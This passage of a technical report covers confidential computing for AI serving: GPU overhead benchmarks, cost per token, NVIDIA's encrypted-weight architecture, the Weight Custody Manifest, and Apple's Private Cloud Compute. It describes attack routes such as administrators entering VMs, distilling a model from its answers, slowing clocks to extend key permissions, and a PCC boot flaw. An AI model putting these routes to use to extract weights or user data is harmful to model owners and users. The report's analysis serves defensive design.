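Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic, because the GPU computes on unencrypted data. The extra time comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid timed kernel launches, the commands that each tell a GPU to run one small program. On a B200, confidential mode raised the time per launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. A model can need hundreds of launches for each step, which produces one new token for every request in the batch. For the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, about 185 launches at roughly 12 extra microseconds each should add 2.2 milliseconds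 per step. The measured step time grew by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79.

Serving software can avoid most of this overhead by recording a fixed sequence of launches, called a CUDA graph, and replaying it with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made the step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

The other large delay comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. An ordinary server does this while the GPU starts on the next step, but in confidential mode the scheduler has to wait for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle. Patched serving software moves the copy to a separate worker so that the scheduler can continue. NVIDIA advertises confidential mode as needing no code changes, which may be true for the model, but serving software needs changes to run fast.

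Loading the weights also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured speeds of 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second. At those speeds, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of memory takes 18 to 52 seconds, compared with under 4 seconds normally. A server usually loads the weights only when it starts.

### Benchmarks on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, the company whose key-release system the previous section described. They used one Intel server with eight B200 GPUs and ran each test with confidential mode and TDX on, then with both off. Their main model was MiniMax-M2.7, which uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token. The results below are for the model split across all eight GPUs, with patched software, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers.

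| Simultaneous requests | Ordinary mode, tokens per second | Confidential mode, tokens per second | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172.7 | 176.7 | None |
| 8 | 892.1 | 895.6 | None |
| 32 | 2,571.5 | 2,449.3 | 4.8% |
| 64 | 4,169.6 | 3,942.6 | 5.4% |
| 128 | 6,041.6 | 5,717.2 | 5.4% |

Single runs like these vary by about two percentage points. Repeated runs with 32 requests put the loss at 2.8% to 3.6%. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput. The eight-GPU server lost more on short answers, 14.4% at 256 tokens, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and that stage makes up more of the total work when the answer is short.

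Latency depended heavily on the software. The table shows two models on a single B200 with 64 simultaneous requests.

| Model | Delay before first token | Time per later token |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion parameters | 1,421 ms, rising to 1,454 ms | 21.81 ms, rising to 22.17 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, unpatched software | 259 ms, rising to 409 ms | 5.48 ms, rising to 8.28 ms |

Nemotron's design already prevents the server from overlapping the token copy with the next step, so it had little throughput to lose. Qwen3-8B lost that overlap, which cut its throughput by 34% to 39%. With the patches, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model lost under 1% of its throughput in a test of up to 32 simultaneous requests. Because that model is much larger than Qwen3-8B, comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the patches. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the patches cut the time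 per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching ordinary mode.

Other companies' tests show a similar divide. NVIDIA reports throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs, using patched software and 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells confidential inference, tested the large model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unpatched software. Confidential computing increased the time between tokens by 118% for a single request and by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts. All three companies have a commercial interest in confidential computing, but Tinfoil published figures that make it look slow. To interpret a quoted figure, a model owner needs to know which serving software was tested.

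It is not entirely clear from the tests why the performance loss is larger with several GPUs than with one. Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining loss to NVLink encryption, which reduces bandwidth by 10% to 18%. Verma and Drean found that each exchange between GPUs also takes roughly 10 to 15 microseconds longer. The delay is about the same on Hopper, which does not encrypt NVLink, and they suspect it comes from set-up work in NVIDIA's firmware. Whatever the cause, splitting a model across fewer GPUs reduces the loss.

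Confidential computing slows fine-tuning more than well-configured inference. In Verma and Drean's tests, throughput fell by 18% to 21% when training all the weights and by about 30% to 32% when training only an adapter.

### Why larger models lose less

Allen and colleagues report an overhead of under 7% for a small Llama model, which is close to what others have measured on Hopper GPUs. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for Llama 3.3 70B.

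A simple calculation accounts for the difference. Suppose each step takes the GPU a time c, and confidential mode adds a fixed time f. Then

share of throughput lost = f / (c + f)

A loss of 8% means f is about 0.087 times c. The 70B model has 8.75 times as many weights as the 8B model. If its steps take 8.75 times as long and f stays the same, the loss is 0.087 / (8.75 + 0.087), or about 1%, which matches the measurement.

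The fit is probably partly a coincidence, since a larger model has more layers and may need more kernel launches. The same reasoning explains why larger batches and longer prompts often reduce the percentage lost. It applies less well when a model needs several GPUs, because the exchanges between them add overhead that grows with the work.

### Cost per million tokens

Throughput figures translate directly into money:

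cost per million tokens = GPUs × hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

At an illustrative price of $5 per GPU per hour, a server with four B200s costs $20 an hour. Running MiniMax-M2.7 in ordinary mode, the server produces 2,458 tokens per second, or 8.85 million an hour, at $2.26 per million. In confidential mode it produces 2,420 per second, or 8.71 million an hour, at $2.30 per million, about 4 cents more.

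The same price gives very different results for Asad and Grunseid's less favourable tests.

| Test | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs, 2,048-token answers | $2.26 | $2.30 | 1.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, 256-token answers | $6.53 | $7.63 | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, unpatched software | $0.12 | $0.20 | 64% |

The percentages would be the same at any hourly price, as long as the operator charges no more for a confidential machine than for an ordinary one. They also depend on the server always being busy.

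### Administrators who can enter the virtual machine

The hardware keeps out the host, but the software inside can still let people in. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kubernetes administrators can enter a confidential virtual machine with a standard command, `kubectl exec`. This gives them full control inside the protected boundary, where they can read sensitive data, and the launch measurements still match. If the operator's staff run the Kubernetes cluster, the operator regains the access that the TEE was supposed to remove.

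EnclaveX addresses this by giving the decryption key to one measured program and not to the virtual machine as a whole:

1. The user writes a policy listing the acceptable machine and program, and sends it to an attestation service that runs in its own TEE.
2. The virtual machine boots with an extra kernel module, which the boot measurements cover.
3. The attestation service checks the evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU, then issues a signing key to the module.
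4. The module hashes the AI program, signs the hash and sends it to the service.
5. If the hash matches the policy, the service sends the decryption key to that program.

EnclaveX also disables memory dumps in the virtual machine's kernel, so an administrator who gets in can't copy the key out of the program's memory.

These additions did not measurably slow inference. Attesting the virtual machine and an H200 GPU took 1.16 seconds, and attesting the program added 0.015 seconds. Attestation could take longer in a production system. The test hardware was a pre-production model, so Schambach and colleagues skipped verifying Intel's signature and some GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognise. The verifier also ran on the same host, which removed network delays.

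In tests by Schambach and colleagues, confidential mode itself lengthened the time between tokens by 35% to 74% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the H200. Verma and Drean report a much smaller slowdown for the same size of model, an 8% loss of throughput. Schambach and colleagues used compact 8-bit weights, 128-token prompts and serving software from January 2025. Compact weights and short prompts give the GPU less work, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the total time, and the older software may have lacked the later fixes.

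The remedy also relies on the virtual machine's kernel. EnclaveX uses the virtual machine's memory encryption and adds none of its own around the program, so only the kernel's restrictions keep an administrator with full control inside the machine from reading the weights. A kernel bug or an overlooked way to read memory could expose the weights. Schambach and colleagues tested speed and attestation but do not report trying to break in as an administrator.

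## Proprietary weights on a customer's own machines

The cloud company in Anthropic's design earns money by renting out machines and has little use for the model itself. A bank or hospital that runs somebody else's model in its own data centre is a riskier operator, because it owns the servers, employs their administrators, supplies the prompts, and might gain a lot from a private copy of the weights.

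Customers still have reasons to want this arrangement. *OML* (2024), a proposal for keeping owners in control of models that others run, points out that users of a closed online service cannot verify how the model behaves or keep their data private. The provider can also filter inputs, alter outputs or replace the model without asking. Customers can avoid these problems by downloading open weights, but the developer then loses control of the model, as NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* acknowledges while arguing for open weights. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, an Illinois law will require large developers to protect their weights against theft and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027.

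### NVIDIA's reference architecture

In 2026 NVIDIA published a reference architecture, a blueprint for other companies to build from, in which the model owner ships encrypted weights and the customer runs them on its own Kubernetes cluster. NVIDIA's *Introduction* presents the design as protecting both sides, whereas an online service mainly protects the model owner and open weights mainly protect the customer's data.

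The design relies on confidential containers. Kubernetes runs software in pods, groups of one or more containers, which normally share the host's operating system kernel. Confidential containers instead run each pod in its own small confidential virtual machine. Kubernetes still chooses a server for the pod and restarts it after a failure, but the host cannot read the pod's memory. This isolation keeps different companies' programs apart, but as in Confidential AI's system, the evidence must also identify the program in each pod.

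The host still has to send requests into the virtual machine, for example to start a container, and a program inside called the Kata agent carries them out. Because the host is untrusted, whoever deploys the pod attaches a policy that limits which requests the agent carries out, and attestation covers that policy. NVIDIA keeps this policy separate from the one for releasing keys. A suitable agent policy can block `kubectl exec`, the command that let administrators into the virtual machines that Schambach and colleagues describe.

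NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has twelve steps, which come down to these:

1. The model owner signs a container image with the serving software, encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy.
2. The supplier of the confidential computing software and the customer register reference values for the guest, the container image, the agent policy and the state of the GPU.
3. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a server with confidential GPUs, which launches it in a measured virtual machine.
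4. A key broker releases the model key after checking evidence about the CPU, GPU, guest, program and policy, and the serving software starts answering the customer's requests.

Step 2 should worry a model owner because the customer helps register the reference values the broker uses to check the customer's own machines. If a customer could add a value without review, it could approve a guest image that copies out the weights. NVIDIA gives a separate key-release authority control of the reference values and requires a review of every new measurement. The model owner therefore has to run that authority or choose someone it trusts to run it.

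The signature in step 1 reveals any change to the serving software but does not hide the code. If the code must also stay secret, the owner can encrypt the whole container image. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes encrypting the image to deliver weights, in a project with Tinfoil.

The first production release came out in May 2026. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists support for the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000, with certain AMD and Intel processors. Every GPU in a server must be in confidential mode, and the customer cannot divide one GPU among several virtual machines, so the server cannot mix confidential and ordinary GPU work. Research and trials are free, but production use requires a licence from NVIDIA. Red Hat also sells a version of the software, but its confidential GPU features were still a technology preview.

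### What each side can see, change and stop

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties. When the customer is both the data owner and the operator, the important divisions are these:

| | Model owner | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | The weights, the serving code and any operating data the customer shares | Prompts, answers, the encrypted weights, performance data and attestation logs |
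| Should not see | Prompts and answers | Readable weights and model keys |
| Can change | The model, the serving software and the conditions for key release | Inputs, users, network paths, log retention and the machines, though an unapproved change to a measured component blocks the next key release |
| Can stop | Future key releases | The whole service, at any moment |

Keeping the weights from the customer depends on hardware, while keeping the customer's data from the model owner depends largely on the serving software. NVIDIA does not expect every customer to read that software, although it says high-assurance deployments may call for source review or reproducible builds. Its threat model excludes a malicious image from the model owner, vulnerable inference code and an application that logs prompts. The claim in NVIDIA's *Conclusion* that only the data owner ever sees the data is therefore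 too strong.

A customer on its own premises controls the network, so unlike a cloud user, it can defend itself by blocking every outgoing connection except the few the system needs. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists connections to the key broker, the container image store and NVIDIA's source of certificates and revocation data. The customer can replace this last source with a local copy.

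The model owner and the customer have conflicting interests in where the key broker runs. If the model owner runs it elsewhere, dishonest serving software could hide prompts in its encrypted messages to the broker. The customer can prevent this by insisting on a broker inside its own data centre. NVIDIA's companion design for ordinary confidential virtual machines, also titled *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, works this way, with the model owner loading its keys and release policy into a key management service on the customer's premises. But the customer then physically controls the service meant to keep the key from it, and NVIDIA's protections do not cover a compromised key-release administrator. A model owner who agrees to this would want the keys in tamper-resistant hardware that the customer's staff cannot administer.

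According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the model owner decides which events the serving software reports, and the operator decides whether to collect them. Logging of prompts and answers should be off by default. In an emergency, the customer's staff can delete or replace a pod, but this gives them no keys. If the repair changes a measured component, the broker releases nothing until somebody approves the new measurement.

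The model owner has less power to stop the service than the table might suggest. In one test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the model owner disables a key, and decryption is expected to fail "during boot or startup". A server that is already running has the weights in memory, so a customer who doesn't restart it could presumably keep using the model after the owner withdraws permission.

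### Conditions attached to the weights

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that once weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a draft open standard, is meant to solve this problem by making permission to use the weights expire. Opaque, the confidential computing company whose technology and teams Anthropic is bringing in, released the draft in September 2026.

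The manifest is a signed file that identifies one set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. Imran Siddique, Opaque's chief platform officer, explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The conditions include the approved measurements of the serving software and the kinds of hardware evidence the broker must receive, such as a GPU report in addition to the CPU quote. The builder, which owns the model, and the custodian, which runs the key-release service, both sign the manifest. A customer acting as its own custodian would control the service meant to keep the key from it, so the choice of custodian matters as much as the list of measurements.

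WCM ties each key release to one runtime, a single running copy of the serving software. As in Anthropic's design, the broker encrypts the model key to a temporary public key that the runtime's evidence covers. In the same evidence, the runtime must also answer a single-use challenge from the broker. A second server running the same approved software has a different key pair and must make its own request.

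### How one measurement reverses the decision

Opaque supplies a small example program that shows how the broker decides. Leaving out the delivery of the key, the rule is roughly:

release = (manifest is the one the broker expects) AND (both signatures are valid) AND (evidence is valid and fresh) AND (measurement is on the approved list)

The program creates a manifest that approves one measurement, signs it with the builder's and custodian's keys, and records the manifest's identity at the broker. It then makes two requests, the second with a different measurement that represents a modified serving program.

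| Check | Approved software | Modified software |
|---|---|---|
| Expected manifest with two valid signatures | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh challenge | Yes | Yes |
| Measurement on the approved list | Yes | No |
| Key released | Yes | No |

Only the measurement differs, but every condition must hold, so the broker refuses the request. It gives the reason as `measurement not in accepted_measurements`.

A customer might try to get around this by writing a second manifest that approves the modified software and signing it with its own keys. The signatures would be valid, but the broker would still withhold the key because it has recorded the identity of the original manifest. A security patch changes the measurement just as a malicious modification would, so a patched server gets no key until the builder and custodian have approved it.

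The example tests only this logic. The broker and the serving software run in one ordinary Python process, the evidence is synthetic, and the key is a placeholder that unlocks no weights. The public test suite is similarly limited. Its 91 checks cover signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the ancestry of derived models, but they use made-up certificate authorities and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence.

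Opaque says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100 and AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. According to Pogorelec, the company reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. That is evidence that the build is reproducible, but both builds came from the same source code. An independent implementation, written by someone else from the specification, could expose ambiguities in the standard or mistakes in Opaque's reading of it. Siddique's article called for such implementations in late September, and nobody appears to have announced one by early December.

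Pogorelec also notes that a valid signature does not show whether the key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. This matters more when the chip is in the customer's own building. The section on TEE.fail covers key-extraction attacks.

### When permission expires

Under WCM, a runtime that has received the key must renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to renew in time, it must stop serving and erase the key, so the model eventually stops if a customer cuts the connection to the broker. In NVIDIA's test, by contrast, revocation takes effect when the server next starts, so a customer could delay it by leaving the server running.

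The length of each permission determines how quickly the model owner can revoke access and how long the customer's service can keep running during a genuine network outage. Suppose a permission lasts L hours and the runtime renews it every R hours. In the worst case, the owner revokes access just after a renewal, and the customer keeps the model for another L hours. If an outage begins just before a renewal, the service can run for only L − R more hours.

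| Permission lasts | Renewal every | Longest delay before revocation works | Shortest outage that stops the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours |
| 30 days | 1 day | 30 days | 29 days |

These settings are only examples. A hospital that uses the model in patient care might insist on the last row, while the owner of a dangerous model would prefer the first. The contract has to specify which settings apply and what the model owner owes the customer if the owner's broker fails. A site with no outside connection needs a broker on the premises, which again raises the question of who controls it.

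Expiry also requires a clock that the customer cannot slow down. If the runtime takes the time from the host, an administrator could slow the clock and make one day's permission last a year. Siddique tells deployment teams to provide a suitable time source and to connect the expiry rule to the software that answers requests. The Agentic AI Foundation article also cautions that a Python program marking a key as erased does not prove that the key has left memory. The decrypted weights must also be erased, because a server that erased only the key could keep using them.

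### Keeping the file and refusing updates

The customer can keep the encrypted weights after the contract ends, because attestation can't prove that the customer has deleted every copy. A contract can require deletion and allow an audit, but an audit can miss a backup. The owner can also disable the key, which makes the file useless if nobody has already extracted the key or the weights. If each customer has a different data key, the owner can cut off one customer without affecting the others. The customer could still keep the file and wait for somebody to break the encryption, like the thieves that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

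Customers can also refuse updates, some with good reason. A bank that has spent months testing one version may not want the model's answers to change, and *OML* lists unannounced model changes among the faults of online services. The risk for the model owner is that a customer keeps running an old serving program with a known bug. The owner can remove that program's measurement from the policy, as described earlier, but this takes effect only when the program next starts, unless a renewal deadline forces the change sooner. A contract might promise support for each version for a fixed period and require the customer to install urgent security patches within days.

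NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* recommends preserving the old measurements so that operators can roll back a faulty update. That is sensible for reliability, but after a security fix the owner needs to keep the old measurements separate from the list of acceptable ones.

A model owner who wants more control can itself run dedicated servers on the customer's premises, an option that NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes. The owner can then install updates without waiting for the customer's administrators, although the customer can still unplug the servers.

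### Copying the model through its answers

None of these measures stops the customer from using the model to train another one. In this method, called distillation, the customer sends many prompts, records the answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. For each answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student assigns to the token the original model chose. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to give the same answer. The customer never needs the weights, and every request can look like normal use to the attestation system. NVIDIA's threat model does not mention this risk, and NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* (2026) covers only restrictions on container software and server configuration.

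A customer with its own server can collect a lot of answers. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, four B200 GPUs running MiniMax-M2.7 in confidential mode produced 2,420 tokens per second. Running constantly for 30 days, that comes to

2,420 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 6.3 billion tokens

This costs $14,400 at the earlier illustrative price of $5 per GPU-hour. The customer also has to pay to train the student, which will probably be weakest on subjects the prompts did not cover. A model built for one narrow task is probably easier to copy than a general one, because fewer prompts are enough to cover what it does.

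RAND's recommended limit on outgoing data would not prevent this, since the limit is meant to slow the theft of weights, which take up far more space than text. If a token takes about four bytes, the yearly limit of 100 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model allows roughly 25 billion tokens of answers.

A token limit works better if the model owner builds it into the measured serving software, where the customer cannot remove it without losing access to the key. The software could count tokens and stop at a monthly quota until the model owner grants more at renewal. The count would have to survive restarts, or the customer could reset it by restarting the pod. A quota can't distinguish a copier from an honest customer with a lot of work. If the contract allows 50 million tokens a day, a copier can still collect 1.5 billion in a month.

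The serving software can also withhold the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose, because the student could learn more from each answer if it had them.

Detection is harder here than with an online service, whose provider can search its traffic for accounts that send suspiciously broad or systematic prompts. In the customer's data centre, the model owner is not supposed to see any prompts. A classifier inside the TEE could look for suspicious prompts and either refuse them or report only how many there were, but the customer would reasonably want to inspect the classifier's code before letting it send anything out.

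The remaining protection is the contract, which can forbid training on the model's answers, restrict who may use the model and give the owner a right to audit. But the customer can train on other machines, where the owner has no attestation and may never learn about it. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, might carry over to a model trained on the answers and serve as evidence, but the customer could weaken it by paraphrasing the answers first. An owner that would be badly hurt by a good imitation may therefore prefer to keep the model on its own servers, where it can at least watch how customers use it.

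## What attestation tells Apple's devices about software on Google's servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually read what users send, but Apple designed PCC so that Apple could not. PCC began on Apple's own servers in 2024, and Apple extended it to Google's in June 2026. A phone checks a server's quote before it sends anything. Model owners face the same kind of decision about whether a hash is enough reason to trust someone else's machine, although they are protecting weights rather than user data.

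### Who owns which part

Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* on 8 June 2026 that it was extending PCC to Google's servers. Those servers handle the hardest tasks, such as complex reasoning and requests in which the model operates other software. PCC also continues to run on Apple's own chips.

| Part | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| AI models | Apple, using the technology behind Google's Gemini models |
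| PCC software | Apple |
| Host software, which runs underneath the virtual machines | Apple and Google, as open source |
| Servers, data centres and the Titan security chip | Google |
| CPUs with TDX | Intel |
| Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode | NVIDIA |

Apple is the model owner, the user is the data owner and Google is the operator. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's Titan chip helps ensure the integrity of the server's hardware and boot process. TDX then isolates the virtual machine, and NVIDIA's confidential mode isolates the GPU.

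Apple's promises concern users' data. Apple does not say whether the design also hides the models' weights from Google, and it may have less reason to hide them, since both companies custom-built the models, according to NVIDIA.

### One request, from the phone to the reply

Apple described the path of a request in *Private Cloud Compute* in 2024, when the service ran only on Apple's own servers. Apple says the core requirements are the same on Google Cloud and has promised a detailed update to its security guide. The guide had no chapter on Google Cloud in July 2026, according to a copy of its contents captured by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company documents. The steps below therefore follow the original design.

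Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email:

1. The phone decides that its own model cannot handle the request.
2. It asks a load balancer for suitable servers, which Apple calls nodes. The load balancer learns which model the request needs but not who the user is, and it returns a small group of nodes.
3. The phone checks each node's certificate and quote, and compares the measurements with the software releases in a public transparency log. It rejects any node that does not match.
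4. It encrypts the request and then encrypts the request's key separately to the public key of each node that passed.
5. A relay that another company runs forwards the request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
6. A gateway checks a token showing that the phone may use PCC. Apple signs these tokens without seeing them, so it should not be able to connect a token to the user who received it.
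7. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

The phone does the job that the key management service does in Anthropic's design, but the key it releases opens only a single request.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices and confirmed that it follows this protocol, with some deviations in how it uses tokens. They also found that the device doesn't tell the user when it sends a request to PCC. Even requests to summarise an email go to PCC, and the user can't choose to use only the local model.

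Step 4 limits what an attacker gains from one compromised node. If the load balancer spreads requests evenly over N nodes and the phone encrypts each request to s of them, one node can decrypt s/N of all requests. With 10,000 nodes and 20 per request, for example, that is 0.2%. The attacker also cannot easily choose whose requests the node can decrypt, because the load balancer does not have the users' identities.

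Apple added further separation on Google's servers. A dedicated process interprets incoming network data, and a separate confidential virtual machine holds the private keys. An attacker who exploited a bug with a malicious request would have to get past both barriers to obtain keys that decrypt other people's requests.

Some requests involve several nodes. According to the July version of the guide, one node can check the others' quotes on the phone's behalf, which Apple calls transitive trust. The phone then relies on the first node's software to reject a bad second node.

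The anonymity of the tokens also depends partly on the node's software. Each single-use token contains a number that the phone computes as

token number = SHA-256(long-lived token || salt)

where the salt is a value stored with the single-use token. Dittmar and colleagues point out that anyone who has the long-lived token and the salts can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple gives that combination only to the node that processes the request. Users therefore have to trust the node not to keep it, and the quote is their evidence for which software the node runs.

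### How the log makes an approval public

A transparency log is a public list that its owner can extend but cannot secretly edit. Apple enters the measurements of all PCC code in one. Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. For four releases a, b, c and d:

left = H(H(a) || H(b))

right = H(H(c) || H(d))

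root = H(left || right)

To show a phone that release c is in the log, the log's server needs to send only H(d) and the left-hand hash. The phone computes H(c) itself, works out the root and compares it with the root the log's owner signed. A proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, so 10 are enough for 1,024 releases. If the owner alters or deletes an old entry, the log no longer matches its earlier root, and anyone who kept that root can detect the change.

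A dishonest owner could still try to show one phone a different log that includes a malicious release. The deception works until somebody compares that phone's root with everyone else's, so outsiders need to monitor the log.

Apple also publishes the software itself. In 2024 it committed to releasing the binaries within 90 days of adding them to the log, or sooner if a relevant software update is available. A release could therefore handle requests for almost three months before anyone outside Apple could examine it. The log would not prevent a malicious release in that time, but Apple could not later deny having approved it.

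Researchers can download the binaries and run them in a virtual machine on a Mac, using tools that Apple introduced in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. They can also check the log's consistency and alter the software to see how it behaves. For Google Cloud, Apple promises to publish all the binaries and to give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode through its bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws.

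### Several hardware roots and one approver

Google runs the machines, but Apple's devices accept only PCC software that Apple has cryptographically approved. If Google replaced the serving program with one that records prompts, phones would not use it. Apple also applies this rule to lower layers of the system than most users of confidential computing do. Ordinary confidential virtual machines are designed to distrust the host, and their attestation does not check what the host runs. Apple instead includes every component in the trusted computing base, from the firmware and the host's operating system up to the application. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that attestation covers both the host and the guest virtual machine.

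Apple also says that attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. An attacker who can forge one vendor's evidence should still fail the check on the other's.

Requiring attestations from two vendors protects against the compromise of one only if both attest to the same component. Intel's quote and NVIDIA's report cover different components, so a genuine NVIDIA report would not expose a forged Intel quote. Google's Titan chip and Intel's processor could provide the needed redundancy if both record how the server booted. Apple's announcement does not specify which roots of trust cover which components.

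Google's position complicates this further, because it both operates the servers and makes one of the roots.

| What goes wrong | What still protects the user |
|---|---|
| TDX has a flaw | Titan's evidence about the host, as long as Google is honest |
| Google is dishonest | Intel's and NVIDIA's evidence, since Google controls Titan |
| Apple approves a malicious release | Nothing at first, though the log preserves evidence of it |

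The first row is a realistic case. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported flaws in TDX firmware that could let an attacker with privileged control of the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its servers. Measuring the host helps against this kind of attack because the attacker must first either take over the approved host software or start different software without the evidence revealing the change.

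Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, to guard against tampering in the supply chain. The ledger can show whether a machine belongs to the fleet, but not who physically controls it (see the section on TEE.fail). In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer on Apple's forum asked what evidence there is of where a given request was processed. The check in step 3 doesn't provide that evidence, because it tests whether a node is approved, not where it is.

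At a conference in June, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented a scale for rating cloud AI services. Level 0 relies on company policy, and Level 1 adds isolated machines with a measured boot. Level 2 adds public verification and anonymous users. Level 3 adds defences against tampered hardware and side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing. The scale helps show how much attestation leaves out, though Apple wrote it with its own design in mind.

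Apple warned in its announcement that the Google servers would get the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview. In June, a phone could therefore have received a valid quote from a system that still lacked some of those protections.

### What is known about each layer

The table shows how much outsiders can learn about each layer of PCC on Google Cloud by rebuilding the software from source code or examining the binary.

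| Layer | Measured? | Published? | Rebuildable from source? | Inspected by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU and GPU firmware | Yes | Partly; much of NVIDIA's is secret | Not as a whole | Partly |
| Host software | Yes | Yes, as open source | Not specified | Open to inspection |
| Guest kernel and operating system | Yes | Binaries promised | Not promised | The version for Apple's own servers |
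| Serving code | Yes | Binaries promised | Not promised | The version for Apple's own servers |
| Configuration | At start-up; later changes only if the software records them | Partly | Does not apply | Partly, on Apple's own servers |
| Weights | Not specified | No | No | Only through the model's answers |
| Prompts and other data loaded later | No | No | Does not apply | No |

The rebuilding column is the weakest. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a blog post, objects that without reproducible builds nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source code is what runs on a node. That is correct, but it would be a bigger problem if Apple published only source code. Apple also publishes binaries, and a researcher can hash one and look for the result in the log. This ties the binary to the software that phones accept, and it doesn't require source code.

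Apple's binaries are hard to understand. Dittmar and colleagues note that they lack symbols, the names of functions and variables that would help a reader follow the program. Apple publishes source code only for selected components.

One experiment by Dittmar and colleagues shows that someone who reads that source code carefully can still be wrong about what the servers do. In the code, the node verifies the signature on a phone's long-lived token. But when the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, Apple's live servers still processed the request. The researchers conclude that the check exists but does not seem to be switched on. This doesn't let an intruder use PCC freely, because the gateway still requires a valid single-use token. Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation without changing the checks.

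They also found that the servers accepted the same single-use token two to five times and accepted tokens from two different devices together, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should prevent this. All these tests predate the move to Google Cloud.

Configuration can cause such differences without any change to the program. The July guide lists settings that can change while a node is running, and the programs that use them. It also describes "cloud-distributed assets", files that a node can receive during a session. A quote covers these settings and files only if the software adds them to its measurements. Otherwise, outsiders need to know the range of permitted settings and check that none could expose user data.

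Weights are even harder to inspect. On its own servers, Apple protects model files from alteration the same way it protects the operating system, but researchers get demonstration models to run rather than the production weights. Dittmar and colleagues tested whether the production model had changed between December 2025 and early March 2026 by repeating selected questions and comparing the answers. The answers were the same, which is good evidence that the model had not changed, but the test would not detect a change that affected only other questions.

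Altered weights could expose private information when the model can operate other software. Without that ability, they would mainly affect the quality of the answers, since the serving code determines what happens to the data. A model that can use tools helps determine which ones are called and what data is sent to them. The serving code therefore has to limit what the tools can receive, regardless of the model's output.

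The last row includes the user's own files, which Apple treats as a possible means of attack. The guide describes a separate worker that decodes images and video so that a malicious file cannot directly reach the programs that use the decoded output. It also describes an agent that keeps a limited amount of information between requests in a conversation. PCC still aims to retain nothing once it has finished processing, but the agent adds to the code researchers have to check to verify this.

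### Approved software with a flaw in it

In May 2026, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, recorded a vulnerability in all releases of the PCC server software before 5E290.3. An attacker in a privileged position on the network could use it to leak sensitive information.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a post by the security company Sentry, contains the finder's account of the flaw. A bug in the program that sets up a node as it boots let an attacker write files with full administrative privileges. The finder used it to redirect the node's reports about inference to an outside server. Apple paid a bounty of $150,000.

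The affected software was Apple's own, so a phone that compared the software's measurements with the log would have found nothing wrong. Attestation had established which code was loaded, but that code was unsafe. Apple had published its software, which helped someone using its research environment find the problem. The published source code showed that a function meant to validate part of the configuration was empty.

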